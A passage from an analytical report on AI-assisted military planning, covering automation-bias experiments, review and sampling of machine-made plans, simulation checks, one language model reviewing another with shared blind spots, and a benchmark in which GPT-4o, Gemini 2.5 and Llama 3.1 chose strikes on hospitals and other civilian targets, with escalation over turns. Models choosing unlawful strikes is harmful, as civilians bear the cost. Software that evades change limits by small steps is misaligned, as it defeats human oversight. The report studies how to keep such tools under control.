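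Kott and colleagues concluded that familiar paper formats are not always a good basis for a tool's display. The animation proposed after the ICCES trial would make it easier to notice two units on the same road. It probably wouldn't make it easier to notice a missing task, such as an ambulance that nobody scheduled, because the task wouldn't appear in the animation.

### Can the reviewers find the errors?

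"Automation bias" is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. "Algorithm aversion" is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Soldiers and cadets in recent experiments showed less automation bias than many critics expected, but the decisions they faced were much simpler than reviewing a whole plan.

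The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a realistic copy of an AI system for military targeting. It included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

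This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine more than a person, but weaker evidence that they find errors. In an invented example, participants approve 80% of strikes recommended by people and 70% of those recommended by AI, but only half of the strikes from each source are justified. The participants are more suspicious of the AI, but they still approve too many strikes from both sources.

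Kahn and colleagues measured errors directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile by comparing the shape of the wings and tail with a guide. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture. After answering, they usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

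In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, the results with AI advice were:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful for judging a reviewer. Its 95% margins are about 4 percentage points for cadets and 3 for civilians, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the civilians had reason to take advice, because they got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

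The last row is harder to interpret. The paper concludes from it that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. But each cadet did five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so the 236 cadets should have received advice in about 524 rounds. The paper counts 516, so the total seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI, although the paper describes counting only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice.

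Cadets also responded to what they were told about the adviser's reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Civilians barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging if such descriptions are accurate, but an exaggerated claim about a planning tool might mislead them more than it would civilians.

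The experiment did not measure errors of omission, which are especially important in a plan. An officer can check an entry for artillery fire against a map, but if the program fails to schedule a search for explosives, the matrix has no entry to check. The cadets also knew that each picture needed a judgment, while an officer reviewing 500 entries, nearly all of them correct, has to stay alert for the few that are wrong.

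A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. A more accurate planning tool may therefore make fewer errors while its users become worse at finding them. If the number of faulty entries per plan falls from 50 to 10, but the share that staff detect falls from 80% to 20%, the number they miss falls only from 10 to 8.

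In other trials, described by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI-generated input made no detectable difference to people's decisions, apparently because they were confident in what they could see for themselves. The researchers caution against assuming the same would happen on a battlefield. People seem even less likely to disregard AI input when judging a plan, because they cannot see for themselves whether a fuel convoy will arrive on time tomorrow.

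*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) reports, citing other research, that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. That is many times the 8.3% estimated for the West Point cadets. Differences in task, time and training could explain part of the gap. Neither number is a safe estimate of how many errors a staff would miss in a machine-made plan.

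### Are the reviewers free to refuse?

The ability to overrule a machine helps only if the person has good grounds for doing so. Sharma recalls the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a warning of incoming missiles as a malfunction. Five years later, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

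A staff officer's freedom to refuse a plan also depends on how quickly the staff can replace it. Suppose the brigade's order is due at 14:00 and a captain finds a serious fault in the plan at 13:30. If the only alternative is to plan by hand, which takes three to four hours, the captain will feel strong pressure to let the fault pass. Software that produces a new plan in 20 seconds can make refusal easier, provided the staff still has time to check the replacement.

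Rank and rules also affect human control over a plan. A captain may not want to override a tool that the division's general has praised. Kahn and colleagues note that an army could instruct personnel through its standard procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Senior leaders would be at fault for the resulting errors, even if a junior officer signed the plan.

People also tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An officer who edits an entry and causes a traffic jam may expect more blame than one who leaves a bad entry alone. If so, approving the plan unchanged is safest for the officer's career, even though the army needs reviewers to correct bad entries.

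### The case for delegating the detail

Human control does not require officers to go back to working out every fuel delivery by hand. A staff that plans manually also has too little time, which, as Rasch and colleagues point out, severely limits the number and variety of options it can explore. The brigade at the bridge could barely have wargamed three concepts in its eight hours. With a tool, it could have tested those three, added a river crossing by boat, and rerun all four with the enemy's tanks arriving an hour earlier.

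Delegation can also free people for work that needs more judgment. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI could give users more time for higher-level choices, such as how to comply with the laws of war, while the system handles technical details. If the commander still sets the concept, those details serve a purpose that a human chose. Commanders already delegate this way to human staffs, and a colonel doesn't check every truck's departure time, whether a captain or a program calculated it.

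That comparison is the strongest part of the case, but it is incomplete. A captain who plans artillery fire near a bridge that the division needs will probably notice the danger without a written rule, and can raise it with the colonel. Officers working on the same plan also notice each other's mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in a US Army corps used the Maven system to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. A staff that small has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

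The Perry World House piece adds that the time goes to higher-level choices "in a perfect world". A headquarters might instead use it to run more operations. Shereshevsky makes a related argument about targeting, developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. Armies have never attacked every target the law allows, partly because they couldn't find them all. If people identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system identifies 50 a day, that practical limit largely disappears. The figures are illustrative, and Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical, but it could also apply to plans, because the labor of planning attacks is one reason armies don't launch more of them.

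### Would a faster opponent force armies to go further?

Lacey argues that militaries will have to delegate more than the details. Once AI can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, which Lacey expects by 2035 at the latest, Lacey predicts that machines will control the decisive early battles and that any military that keeps humans in or on the loop will lose. As evidence, Lacey writes that Maven increased targeting speed fivefold and that adding the language model Claude increased it another tenfold. According to Lacey, this enabled US forces to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

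The argument is strongest where a few seconds decide the outcome, as in missile defense. It is weaker for a brigade, because faster planning doesn't make trucks and soldiers move faster. Suppose software cuts the brigade's planning from eight hours to ten minutes, and the battalions still need 16 hours to prepare. An hour of human review would lengthen the process by about 6%. The brigade could still miss an opportunity because of that delay, but a plan that sends fuel to the wrong place could do more harm.

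CADET's developers quote General Patton's view that a good plan executed violently now is better than a perfect plan next week. The maxim supports finishing a plan in hours instead of days, but a commander can't use it to decide whether to skip a 20-minute check.

*Prediction and Judgment*, an article by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, offers a more general reply. As AI makes prediction easier, the things needed to use predictions well become more valuable, especially good data and clear judgment. Lacey could answer that the AI in question would have better judgment too. That answer works if judgment means skill in weighing options, which Lacey already assumes the machine has. But if judgment means deciding how many soldiers' lives a bridge is worth, people still have reason to want the decision made by someone answerable to them, even if a more skillful machine can inform it.

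Lacey also concludes that officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever. On this view, humans would exercise most of their control by stating the intent before the battle. An error in that statement would be much harder to correct, because nobody would be reviewing the orders that follow from it.

Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, makes the less drastic proposal that commanders should treat AI agents as subordinates, give them a clear intent, test them on real missions, and personally own every risk. Nichols tried this at home with dozens of agents that look for underpriced computer hardware, even when Nichols is unreachable. Like Lacey's argument, this approach relies on a commander's intent to guide work that nobody reviews step by step. But unlike a bad attack, a bad purchase costs only some money and can often be reversed.

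Nichols also gives a reason to be cautious about treating agents like human subordinates. In one set of tests, a 2026 model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older could do. A commander who has seen a captain handle a difficult attack can reasonably assume that the captain knows trucks need fuel, but an AI agent's success at a difficult task doesn't guarantee success at an easy one. Nichols proposes qualifying agents task by task, which makes sense, but the army would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

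### Does delegation erode skill?

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry that commanders who defer to software over many years may never develop the ability they need to notice when it is wrong. They draw on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. Officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated practice in making their own judgments.

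A lieutenant who learns to plan with the tool might know how to approve a plan but not how to make one. The ICCES trial could not have detected this problem, because its officers had learned to plan long before they saw the tool. The problem would matter most when the computers fail. Rasch and colleagues repeat an Army saying that a map with a hole in it is still usable, unlike a computer with a hole in it.

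But tools could also provide more practice. In an eight-hour training day, a group could make two detailed plans by hand or review 20 plans from a tool like CADET, at 24 minutes each. The group could then run the plans in a simulation to see which ones failed. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends such exercises, with compulsory periods of reflection to limit automation bias. Reviewing plans is a different skill from making them, though, so officers probably need to practice both, just as pilots who mostly use an autopilot still practice flying by hand.

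To settle the question, an army would have to follow two groups of officers for several years, one of which planned mainly with software, and then test both without it. The arguments on both sides are based mostly on theory and on analogy with other jobs. The Australian Army Research Centre says that both optimists and pessimists assume people will pay attention to the tools.

### Does it narrow the options or make plans predictable?

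Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many headquarters use similar AI models and so may all overlook the same possibility. The developers' political and ethical choices may also affect every plan, even though no commander made them. For example, a developer who sets the acceptable trade-off between friendly and enemy losses is making a decision most people would expect a commander to make.

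An enemy could also exploit uniform plans, as some officers warned CADET's developers. The developers replied that a fast tool lets staffs explore more options, including unconventional ones. Their reply is reasonable, but neither of their trials included someone trying to predict the plans.

The danger depends on what the software writes. An enemy with a copy of CADET would still have to guess the commander's concept, but with a correct guess could use the program to work out roughly when the guns would move. If a tool writes the concept itself, the enemy could describe the brigade's situation to a similar model many times and count the answers. If eight out of ten recommended the forest, the enemy would know to put its mines there.

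A commander can reduce the risk that an enemy predicts the plan by sometimes choosing a less obvious option, but this may mean giving up the better plan. Human staffs face the same trade-off, because an enemy can read their doctrine and study their past battles. It is therefore an open question whether a particular tool makes an army more predictable than it already was.

### How to design a better review

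Several changes to the review could make approval closer to a decision, and some require little more than using the same 20 minutes differently.

A staff could check a random sample of tasks instead of skimming them all. If the sample is 50 out of 500, the reviewer has 24 seconds for each task. If 15 of the 500 are faulty, the sample has about an 80% chance of including at least one, which would be a reason to examine the rest. If only one is faulty, the chance is 10%. Sampling is therefore a good way to notice that a tool is performing badly, but it will probably miss a single faulty task, such as the one that destroys the bridge.

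Ranking tasks by consequence addresses that weakness. A reviewer who looks only at the 25 most important tasks has 48 seconds for each. But if the tool decides which tasks are important, it can rank them wrongly. A tool with no rule about damage to bridges would probably list the shelling as routine fire support. The commander could instead name categories that always need review, such as fire near the objective, irreversible actions and tasks on which the whole plan depends. The staff could then spend most of its time on those and the rest on a random sample of the other tasks, in case the ranking has missed something.

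Showing assumptions and alternatives helps a reviewer question an entry without reconstructing it. If the entry "Route through the village, 60 minutes" also states that 40 of those minutes are in enemy view, and that the forest route takes 90 minutes with 5 in view, the officer can choose between the routes rather than just approve the one given. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. But a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs make people check the output for themselves.

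If officers plan before they see the machine's answer, they have something to compare it with. They could do this in 20 minutes, without writing all 500 tasks, by estimating when each battalion will arrive, where it will need artillery and what could go wrong. This is one of the few remedies that can reveal a missing task, because the officers have already listed what they expect. The West Point participants also answered before they received advice, which may have helped keep their error rate low, though the experiment had no group that saw the advice first. People who plan first may also become attached to their own answer and reject a better one.

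Planting known errors in a plan tests how well reviewers find mistakes. Suppose someone secretly adds ten faulty entries, and the staff finds six of them along with nine real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the staff has found about 60% of them, so the plan originally had about 15 and six remain. This estimate is rough. With only ten planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 26% to 88%, which would leave between one and 25 real errors. The estimate of remaining errors will also be too low if the planted errors are obvious, such as a tank on an air mission, while the real ones are harder to spot, such as the wrong sensor for the weather.

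Planted errors may also counteract the complacency that a very accurate tool encourages, since reviewers know that every plan contains an error to find. But a planted error could end up in the real order, so the software has to track each one and remove it before anyone signs. A cautious army might use the method only in training.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend having people whose job is to challenge the plan, and "narrative audits", which turn a commander's reasoning into an accountable record. Writing down reasons can expose gaps in the commander's understanding, but only if the commander does the writing, because a language model could produce a convincing justification for almost any plan in seconds.

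The staff also needs limits on what the software may change by itself after approval. The commander could allow it to delay a movement by up to 15 minutes or swap one fuel truck for another, but require a person to approve any new target, any change of route and any fire near the bridge. This keeps people in the loop for the important changes and on the loop for the rest, which partly answers the argument about tempo. The limits have to apply to the total change since the last approval. Otherwise, the software could delay 2nd Battalion by 15 minutes four times, and the battalion would reach the bridge an hour after the attack on the road had alerted the enemy.

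## Checking a plan and the tool that made it

Before a staff can review a plan, it has to decide what to check the plan against. Engineers use verification to test whether a plan or a tool meets its specification, the written list of what it has to do, and validation to test whether the specification fits real-world conditions.

A plan can pass verification and still be a poor plan. For example, the DASH-2 software proposed infrared-guided weapons for cloudy weather. Suppose the specification for such a tool requires only that the weapon is available, is within range, can destroy the target and can arrive on time. The proposal would meet all four requirements and pass verification. But an infrared sensor cannot detect a target through thick cloud, so the weapon would probably miss. Checking the proposal against the specification would not reveal this problem, because the specification doesn't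 mention the weather.

The developers could add a fifth requirement that rules out infrared weapons under cloud. Verification would then catch this mistake, as long as the tool has accurate weather data. If the forecast is six hours old and clouds have since moved in, the same proposal would pass all five checks and still fail when carried out.

A tool can also fail verification. CADET's minefield rule fails because its pseudocode can omit an ammunition resupply that its description requires. A programmer could find this fault by comparing the two, without knowing much about artillery, but someone had to know how infrared sensors work to notice that the weather was missing.

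### What each kind of check can find

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency of times and resources** | No unit is in two places at once and no stock falls below zero, if the data are right | Anything the data leave out |
| **Review of rules and data** | Individual rules and numbers are plausible and up to date | Missing rules, and faults that appear only when several rules interact |
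| **Repeated simulation** | How the result changes when the assumptions change | Errors in the simulation itself |
| **Expert critique** | Omissions and poor judgment that no program looks for | Conflicts scattered across hundreds of entries |
| **Field rehearsal** | Whether real people and vehicles can do the task in the time | What the real enemy will do |

Only the check of the plan can give a proof. A plan has a limited number of entries, so a program can examine all of them, and it can also cover a range of conditions. Suppose 2nd Battalion leaves at 03:30 to drive 20 km through the forest and must arrive by 06:00. A program can prove that the battalion will be on time if it averages at least 8 km an hour, but not that it will manage that speed.

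A checking program can be much simpler than a planner because it doesn't have to choose anything. To catch CADET's ammunition fault, it would subtract the 144 shells a minefield needs from the stock at the guns and report the shortage. It wouldn't use the faulty resupply rule, so it wouldn't repeat the mistake. But it would still miss the shortage if the recorded stock were wrong.

People have to review rules and data, but software can help by checking them against general expectations, such as that attackers should not lose a smaller share of their force when the defender is stronger. That check would have flagged the odd entries in the Swedish battalion planner's loss table. A language model is much harder to review this way because its behavior depends on billions of learned numbers instead of rules an officer could read. Reviewers can still read the model's instructions and the data it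 receives.

A staff can test a plan in simulation by running it many times from the same starting conditions, changing only the random numbers that decide hits and misses, or by changing the conditions themselves. These tests correspond roughly to reliability and robustness, as defined in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Reliability is performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness is maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. To vary the conditions for the attack on the bridge, the staff could try three speeds for the forest drive, three arrival times for the enemy's tanks and three levels of enemy strength, which makes 27 combinations. If the plan fails in all nine cases in which the tanks come early, the staff knows to watch for their early arrival, even if it doesn't trust the exact losses the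 simulation predicts.

If a plan succeeds in all of 100 random runs, its true failure rate in the simulation could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. More runs would narrow that range but would not make the simulation represent the battle more accurately.

Experts can notice problems that a simulation leaves out, such as clouds, and can sometimes predict its result. When Huang and colleagues compared seven air-strike plans, a language model that read the plans ranked one of them fourth. The plan sounded reasonable but exposed the aircraft to fire from defenders who could predict their movements. Human experts and the simulation both ranked it sixth.

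A rehearsal can reveal a problem that nobody thought of. If a company drives 20 km along a similar track at night and takes three and a half hours, the staff learns that the speed it assumed is wrong, even if it doesn't know why. But the brigade cannot rehearse on the road the enemy is defending, and a rehearsal uses time and fuel that the battalions need for other preparations.

### What cadets found with Norway's SWAP

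SWAP (Simulation-supported Wargaming for Analysis of Plans) is a research prototype from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. The user draws a course of action on a digital map, giving units tasks such as "move", "seize" or "support by fire". Units can wait for each other at phase lines, which the user draws across their routes. The software breaks each task into simple orders for platoons. A commercial simulator then moves the units, simulates fights, and calculates losses, time, fuel and ammunition. SWAP suggests routes and vantage points but, unlike CADET, doesn't write the plan.

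In February 2019, 52 final-year cadets at the Norwegian Military Academy tried SWAP in 17 groups. Each group planned one battalion operation with SWAP and another with a paper map, spending two hours on each. About half the groups started with SWAP. A fuller report, *Cloud-based decision support system for planning military operations* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2020), says the researchers told the cadets to put testing SWAP ahead of producing a good briefing. The researchers concede that this made the comparison somewhat unfair. Both publications report generally positive feedback from the cadets, but neither measures whether SWAP led to better plans.

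A simulation can change a plan. One group simulated an attack along a main road and found that more engineers were lost than in any of its other options. In its briefing, the group recommended that the engineers follow another squadron until they reached the minefields they had to clear.

The trial's user manual gives reasons to be careful with that result. Simulated engineers cleared a minefield by standing still for an hour. Other units could drive through an uncleared minefield, though the cadets were asked in the manual not to let them. Artillery had no effect, so enemy guns could not hit the waiting engineers and friendly guns could not protect them. The simulated losses are therefore weak evidence for keeping engineers behind other troops until they are needed, though doing so is probably sensible anyway.

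SWAP would also have passed the earlier plan in which shelling brought down the bridge. The simulated shells would have done nothing, and the "seize" task would have ended once no defenders remained in the area. The cadets suggested letting users set measurable end-states, such as control of a piece of ground, at which the simulation would stop. If the end-state were "the division has crossed", the simulation would at least test the plan against its purpose, though it would still need a way to calculate bridge damage.

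SWAP ran about seven times faster than real time, which was too slow. At that speed, a 12-hour battle takes an hour and 43 minutes, and the 27 variations of the bridge attack would take 46 hours on one simulator. The cadets therefore could not both simulate several courses of action and finish their briefing. They also learned that it made more sense to simulate a few tasks, look at the result and then plan the next ones. The prototype made this difficult because it returned every unit to its starting position whenever the user went back to planning.

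Seehuus and colleagues had not thoroughly validated the simulator's models or the terrain tools, and they say both need this validation before anyone uses them for decision support. They also conclude from the feedback that users must know a simulation's limits. A manual that lists these limits helps, but a cadet who sees a loss figure on the screen also needs to know which of them affected it.

### The same AI on both sides of a wargame

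The enemy in SWAP's trial followed a script, but the US Air Force wants opponents that react. In November 2025, it asked companies for systems in which AI agents represent "every entity" in a wargame and respond to events on their own, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026). Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said a year later that the tools for exploring friendly courses of action would work equally well for the enemy's, and that "we definitely plan to apply them to both."

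A simulated enemy that reacts could expose many weaknesses that a scripted one would miss. But if one model both writes the plan and plays the enemy, it may overlook the same move in both roles. Suppose it never considers that the enemy might let half the brigade cross a bridge and then destroy the bridge. The plan makes no provision for this and the simulated enemy never tries it, so the plan wins 100 games out of 100 despite the weakness.

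Niewood recognizes that adversaries "may think differently than we do", and the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries might use AI. Niewood also suggests building AI personas of commanders and operators. Researchers could validate a persona of an American commander by comparing its choices with those of real commanders in exercises. A persona of a Chinese commander would be harder to validate because China has not recently fought a major regional war that outsiders could observe.

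### A second language model as the checker

A similar problem arises when one language model writes a plan and another reviews it, though there are good arguments for this arrangement. The reviewer starts without the planner's reasoning, so that reasoning can't bias its review. Developers can tell it to only look for faults, and finding a fault is often easier than writing a faultless plan. It can also detect the conflict between "so that the division can cross" and "artillery fires on the bridge", even if nobody has written a rule about bridges.

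A reviewer that catches 90% of faults in general may catch a smaller share of the faults a particular planner makes, and would then leave more than a tenth of them. In an invented example, a planner writes 1,000 plans, and 200 contain a serious fault. If the reviewer misses 10% of these, 20 faulty plans remain.

Now suppose that half of the 200 faults come from a misunderstanding that both models share, and that the reviewer misses 90% of those. It lets through 90 of the 100 shared faults and 10 of the 100 others, so 100 faulty plans remain instead of 20. A second reviewer with the same weaknesses doesn't help much:

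| | Faulty plans before review | After one reviewer | After two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No shared faults** | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| **Half of the faults shared** | 200 | 100 | 82 |

Language models can share faults because they learned from similar text or are copies of the same model. They can also share faulty inputs. Even very different models will overlook the clouds if none of them receives a weather report. A different kind of check, such as a mapping program, a live weather feed or an experienced officer, is therefore likely to catch more errors than another language model would.

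Developers also need to test a reviewer on the planner's real mistakes. In the example, the reviewer misses half of the faults in this planner's work, but a test with invented faults might show that it misses only 10%.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that a language model can be a lenient test of a plan. In one experiment, GLM-5, a general-purpose model, controlled the air defenses against plans by three other models, at two levels of difficulty. On average, the plans succeeded 71% of the time against GLM-5, 40% against a simple opponent with no predictive model, and 34% against the opponent trained for the job. GLM-5 was easier to beat than the simple opponent in five of the six cases and equally hard in the sixth. The published percentages suggest that each GLM-5 result may come from as few as 15 runs, so these results are rough, but the gap is large.

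The researchers left out runs in which GLM-5 would have tested its own plans, to avoid "self-evaluation ambiguity". This was reasonable, but it means the experiment doesn't measure how much harder it is for a model to find weaknesses in its own plans.

### What a gain of 31.8% in suppression measures

The trained opponent reportedly raised the average "suppression rate" (1 minus the plan's success rate) by 31.8% compared with a rule-based validator. "Validator" here means the simulated defenders, not the agent of the same name that checks IFPV's plans for broken rules. If a plan succeeds in 40% of simulated battles, its suppression rate is 60%, and a relative increase of 31.8% would raise that to 79%.

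The suppression rate measures how hard it is to win in the simulation, not how often the validator is right about a plan. If the defenders' missiles never missed, the rate would be close to 100%, but a staff would learn nothing because every plan would fail.

The paper also says the trained opponent is better at separating strong plans from weak ones, but the success rates don't support this. Average success for the four general-purpose planners ranged from 5% to 59% against the simple opponent and from 3% to 49% against the trained one, a slightly narrower spread. The trained opponent did give more detail about failures. Both opponents defeated all of GLM-5's plans in the difficult scenario, but the trained one scored about 20 hits per battle and the simple one about 12.

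To judge a validator, one needs to know how many bad plans it passes and how many good ones it rejects. Suppose 80 of 100 plans would work. Validator A rejects 15 of the 20 bad plans and 5 good ones. Validator B rejects 18 bad plans and 40 good ones. B catches only three more bad plans than A but rejects 35 more good ones. That might be acceptable if the planner can write new plans in seconds, but probably not if each one takes a staff all day.

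Finding out which plans would really work requires evidence from outside the simulation, such as exercises, and IFPV has none so far. Its trained opponent learned from movements recorded in the same simulator that tests the plans, so any mistake in how the simulator models aircraft or missiles affects both the opponent and the test.

### Testing models for harm to civilians

A plan can also succeed by attacking targets that the laws of war protect, and a validator that scores only success would approve it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) built a benchmark to measure the tendency to choose such targets in three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

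Each model ran 30 simulated crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each crisis, the same model controlled six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and strikes on 15 kinds of target. Five of these kinds were military, five were civilian (such as a hospital or a refugee camp), and five were "dual-use", with both military and civilian functions (such as a bridge or a port).

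The benchmark has four measures. Two count the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets per simulation. The other two use a casualty value for each target, averaged from three real attacks in a conflict database. A bridge, for example, has a value of 5, and a hospital has a value of 210. One of these two measures is the average value of the strikes a model chose, and the other is the average of the highest value in each simulation.

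| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Civilian strikes were a small part of what the models did. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns could take up to 252 actions, so Llama's 3.47 strikes were about 1.4% of the maximum. But even one strike on a hospital would be a grave failure. Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically significant amount in civilian strikes, while GPT-4o's count was not clearly different from either. All three had similar dual-use figures, which are not counts of violations because such strikes can be lawful in some circumstances.

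The average casualty value also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing each model on a single decision would not have revealed this. The increase matters for planning tools because a staff may ask a model to revise a plan many times as a battle develops.

These percentages don't predict how often a planning tool would propose an unlawful attack, because the models were playing governments in a crisis, not drafting a brigade's plan. Drinkall notes that half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and that there was no human group for comparison. Newer models have also superseded all three. For instance, IFPV's tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than Gemini 2.5.

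The benchmark is still useful because anyone can run it on a newer model. But even if a new model made no civilian strikes in 30 simulations, the true share of simulations with such a strike could still be as high as about 10%.

### Why a tested tool needs testing again

A tool's test results apply to the version tested, and new data can change its plans even if the software stays the same. Suppose intelligence officers learn that an enemy gun can fire 40 km instead of 25. Under its rule for a passage of lines, CADET plans a response to enemy guns within range. It might now plan for six enemy batteries instead of two and reserve every friendly gun to respond to them, leaving no artillery for the attack on the ridge.

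Users' edits to rules can have similar side effects. Because CADET's task classes share procedures, an officer who lowers the fuel consumption for "move" to suit trucks could also lower it for tanks, which might then run out of fuel on the way to the bridge. Updating a language model may change any of the tool's answers, even though nobody has edited a rule.

The usual remedy is a regression test, in which developers rerun a fixed set of problems after every change. Suppose the old version of a tool gives invalid plans for 16 of 200 problems, and the new version for 8. The new version is better on average, but if the old version handled six of those eight problems correctly, officers who know the old version's weak points will look for errors in the wrong places. Henley describes an algorithm change that would have helped in one DASH-2 case, but only a wider retest could show whether it would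 have made other cases worse.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that constantly changing models make the traditional approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. US policy makes these changes more frequent. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy requires the department to remove "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The department reasons that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". This argument has some merit, because staffs waiting for a new model must keep working with the old one's faults.

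Thirty days is enough for automated tests. A computer could run the 200 problems overnight, and if 20 of the plans changed significantly, an officer could review them in eight hours at CADET's rate of 24 minutes per plan. But thirty days is probably not enough time to organize a field exercise, so staffs could receive a model, and then its replacement, before any brigade had tried the first one against a live opponent.

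The White House memorandum, signed on June 5, 2026, calls for both rapid deployment and rigorous testing. It gave the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Two White House officials review the methods before any publication, and some may be classified. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if funding is available.

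Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for making sure AI is reliable and directs no money to the work. The memorandum does assign the writing of test methods, but the Pentagon may not have enough people to carry out the tests. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. The number of tools to test may also grow, because guidance on writing military software with AI took effect on September 8, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

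Speed gained by skipping tests may not last, because operators stop using systems they don't trust, as Kane and Chaudhry point out. Staffs can limit the damage from faults discovered late by recording which versions of the model, rules and data produced each plan. If a test on Tuesday reveals a fault in the version installed on Monday, they can find the affected plans and check them before the battalions set off.

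## Legal duties and responsibility for a planned operation

Testing makes a tool less likely to put a bad entry into a plan. The people who use the plan have duties under the law of war (international humanitarian law), and most of those duties apply before anyone fires.

Three rules protect civilians during attacks. The rule of distinction allows forces to attack only enemy fighters, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building or bridge is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The bridge in the brigade's attack qualifies because the enemy's tanks depend on it, even if farmers also drive over it. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct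 military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take practical steps to find out what they are attacking and to reduce harm to civilians.

### What Article 57 requires of a planner

The fullest list of precautions an attacker must take is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Queguiner, a lawyer writing in the Red Cross's law journal, treats Article 57 as a primary source for these duties.

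| Paragraph | Duty | Example from the attack on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | Send the fuel convoy around a crowded village |
| 2(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military | Check that soldiers still use a building on the ridge |
| 2(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm | Use infantry instead of shells near houses |
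| 2(a)(iii) | Refrain from an attack with excessive expected civilian harm | Drop the shelling of a full apartment block |
| 2(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it is unlawful | Stop the guns when a drone shows children in the building |
| 2(c) | Give effective warning, unless circumstances do not permit | Warn a village, if this would not give away the attack |
| 3 | Among targets of similar military value, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Stop the tanks at an empty crossroads, not in a town |

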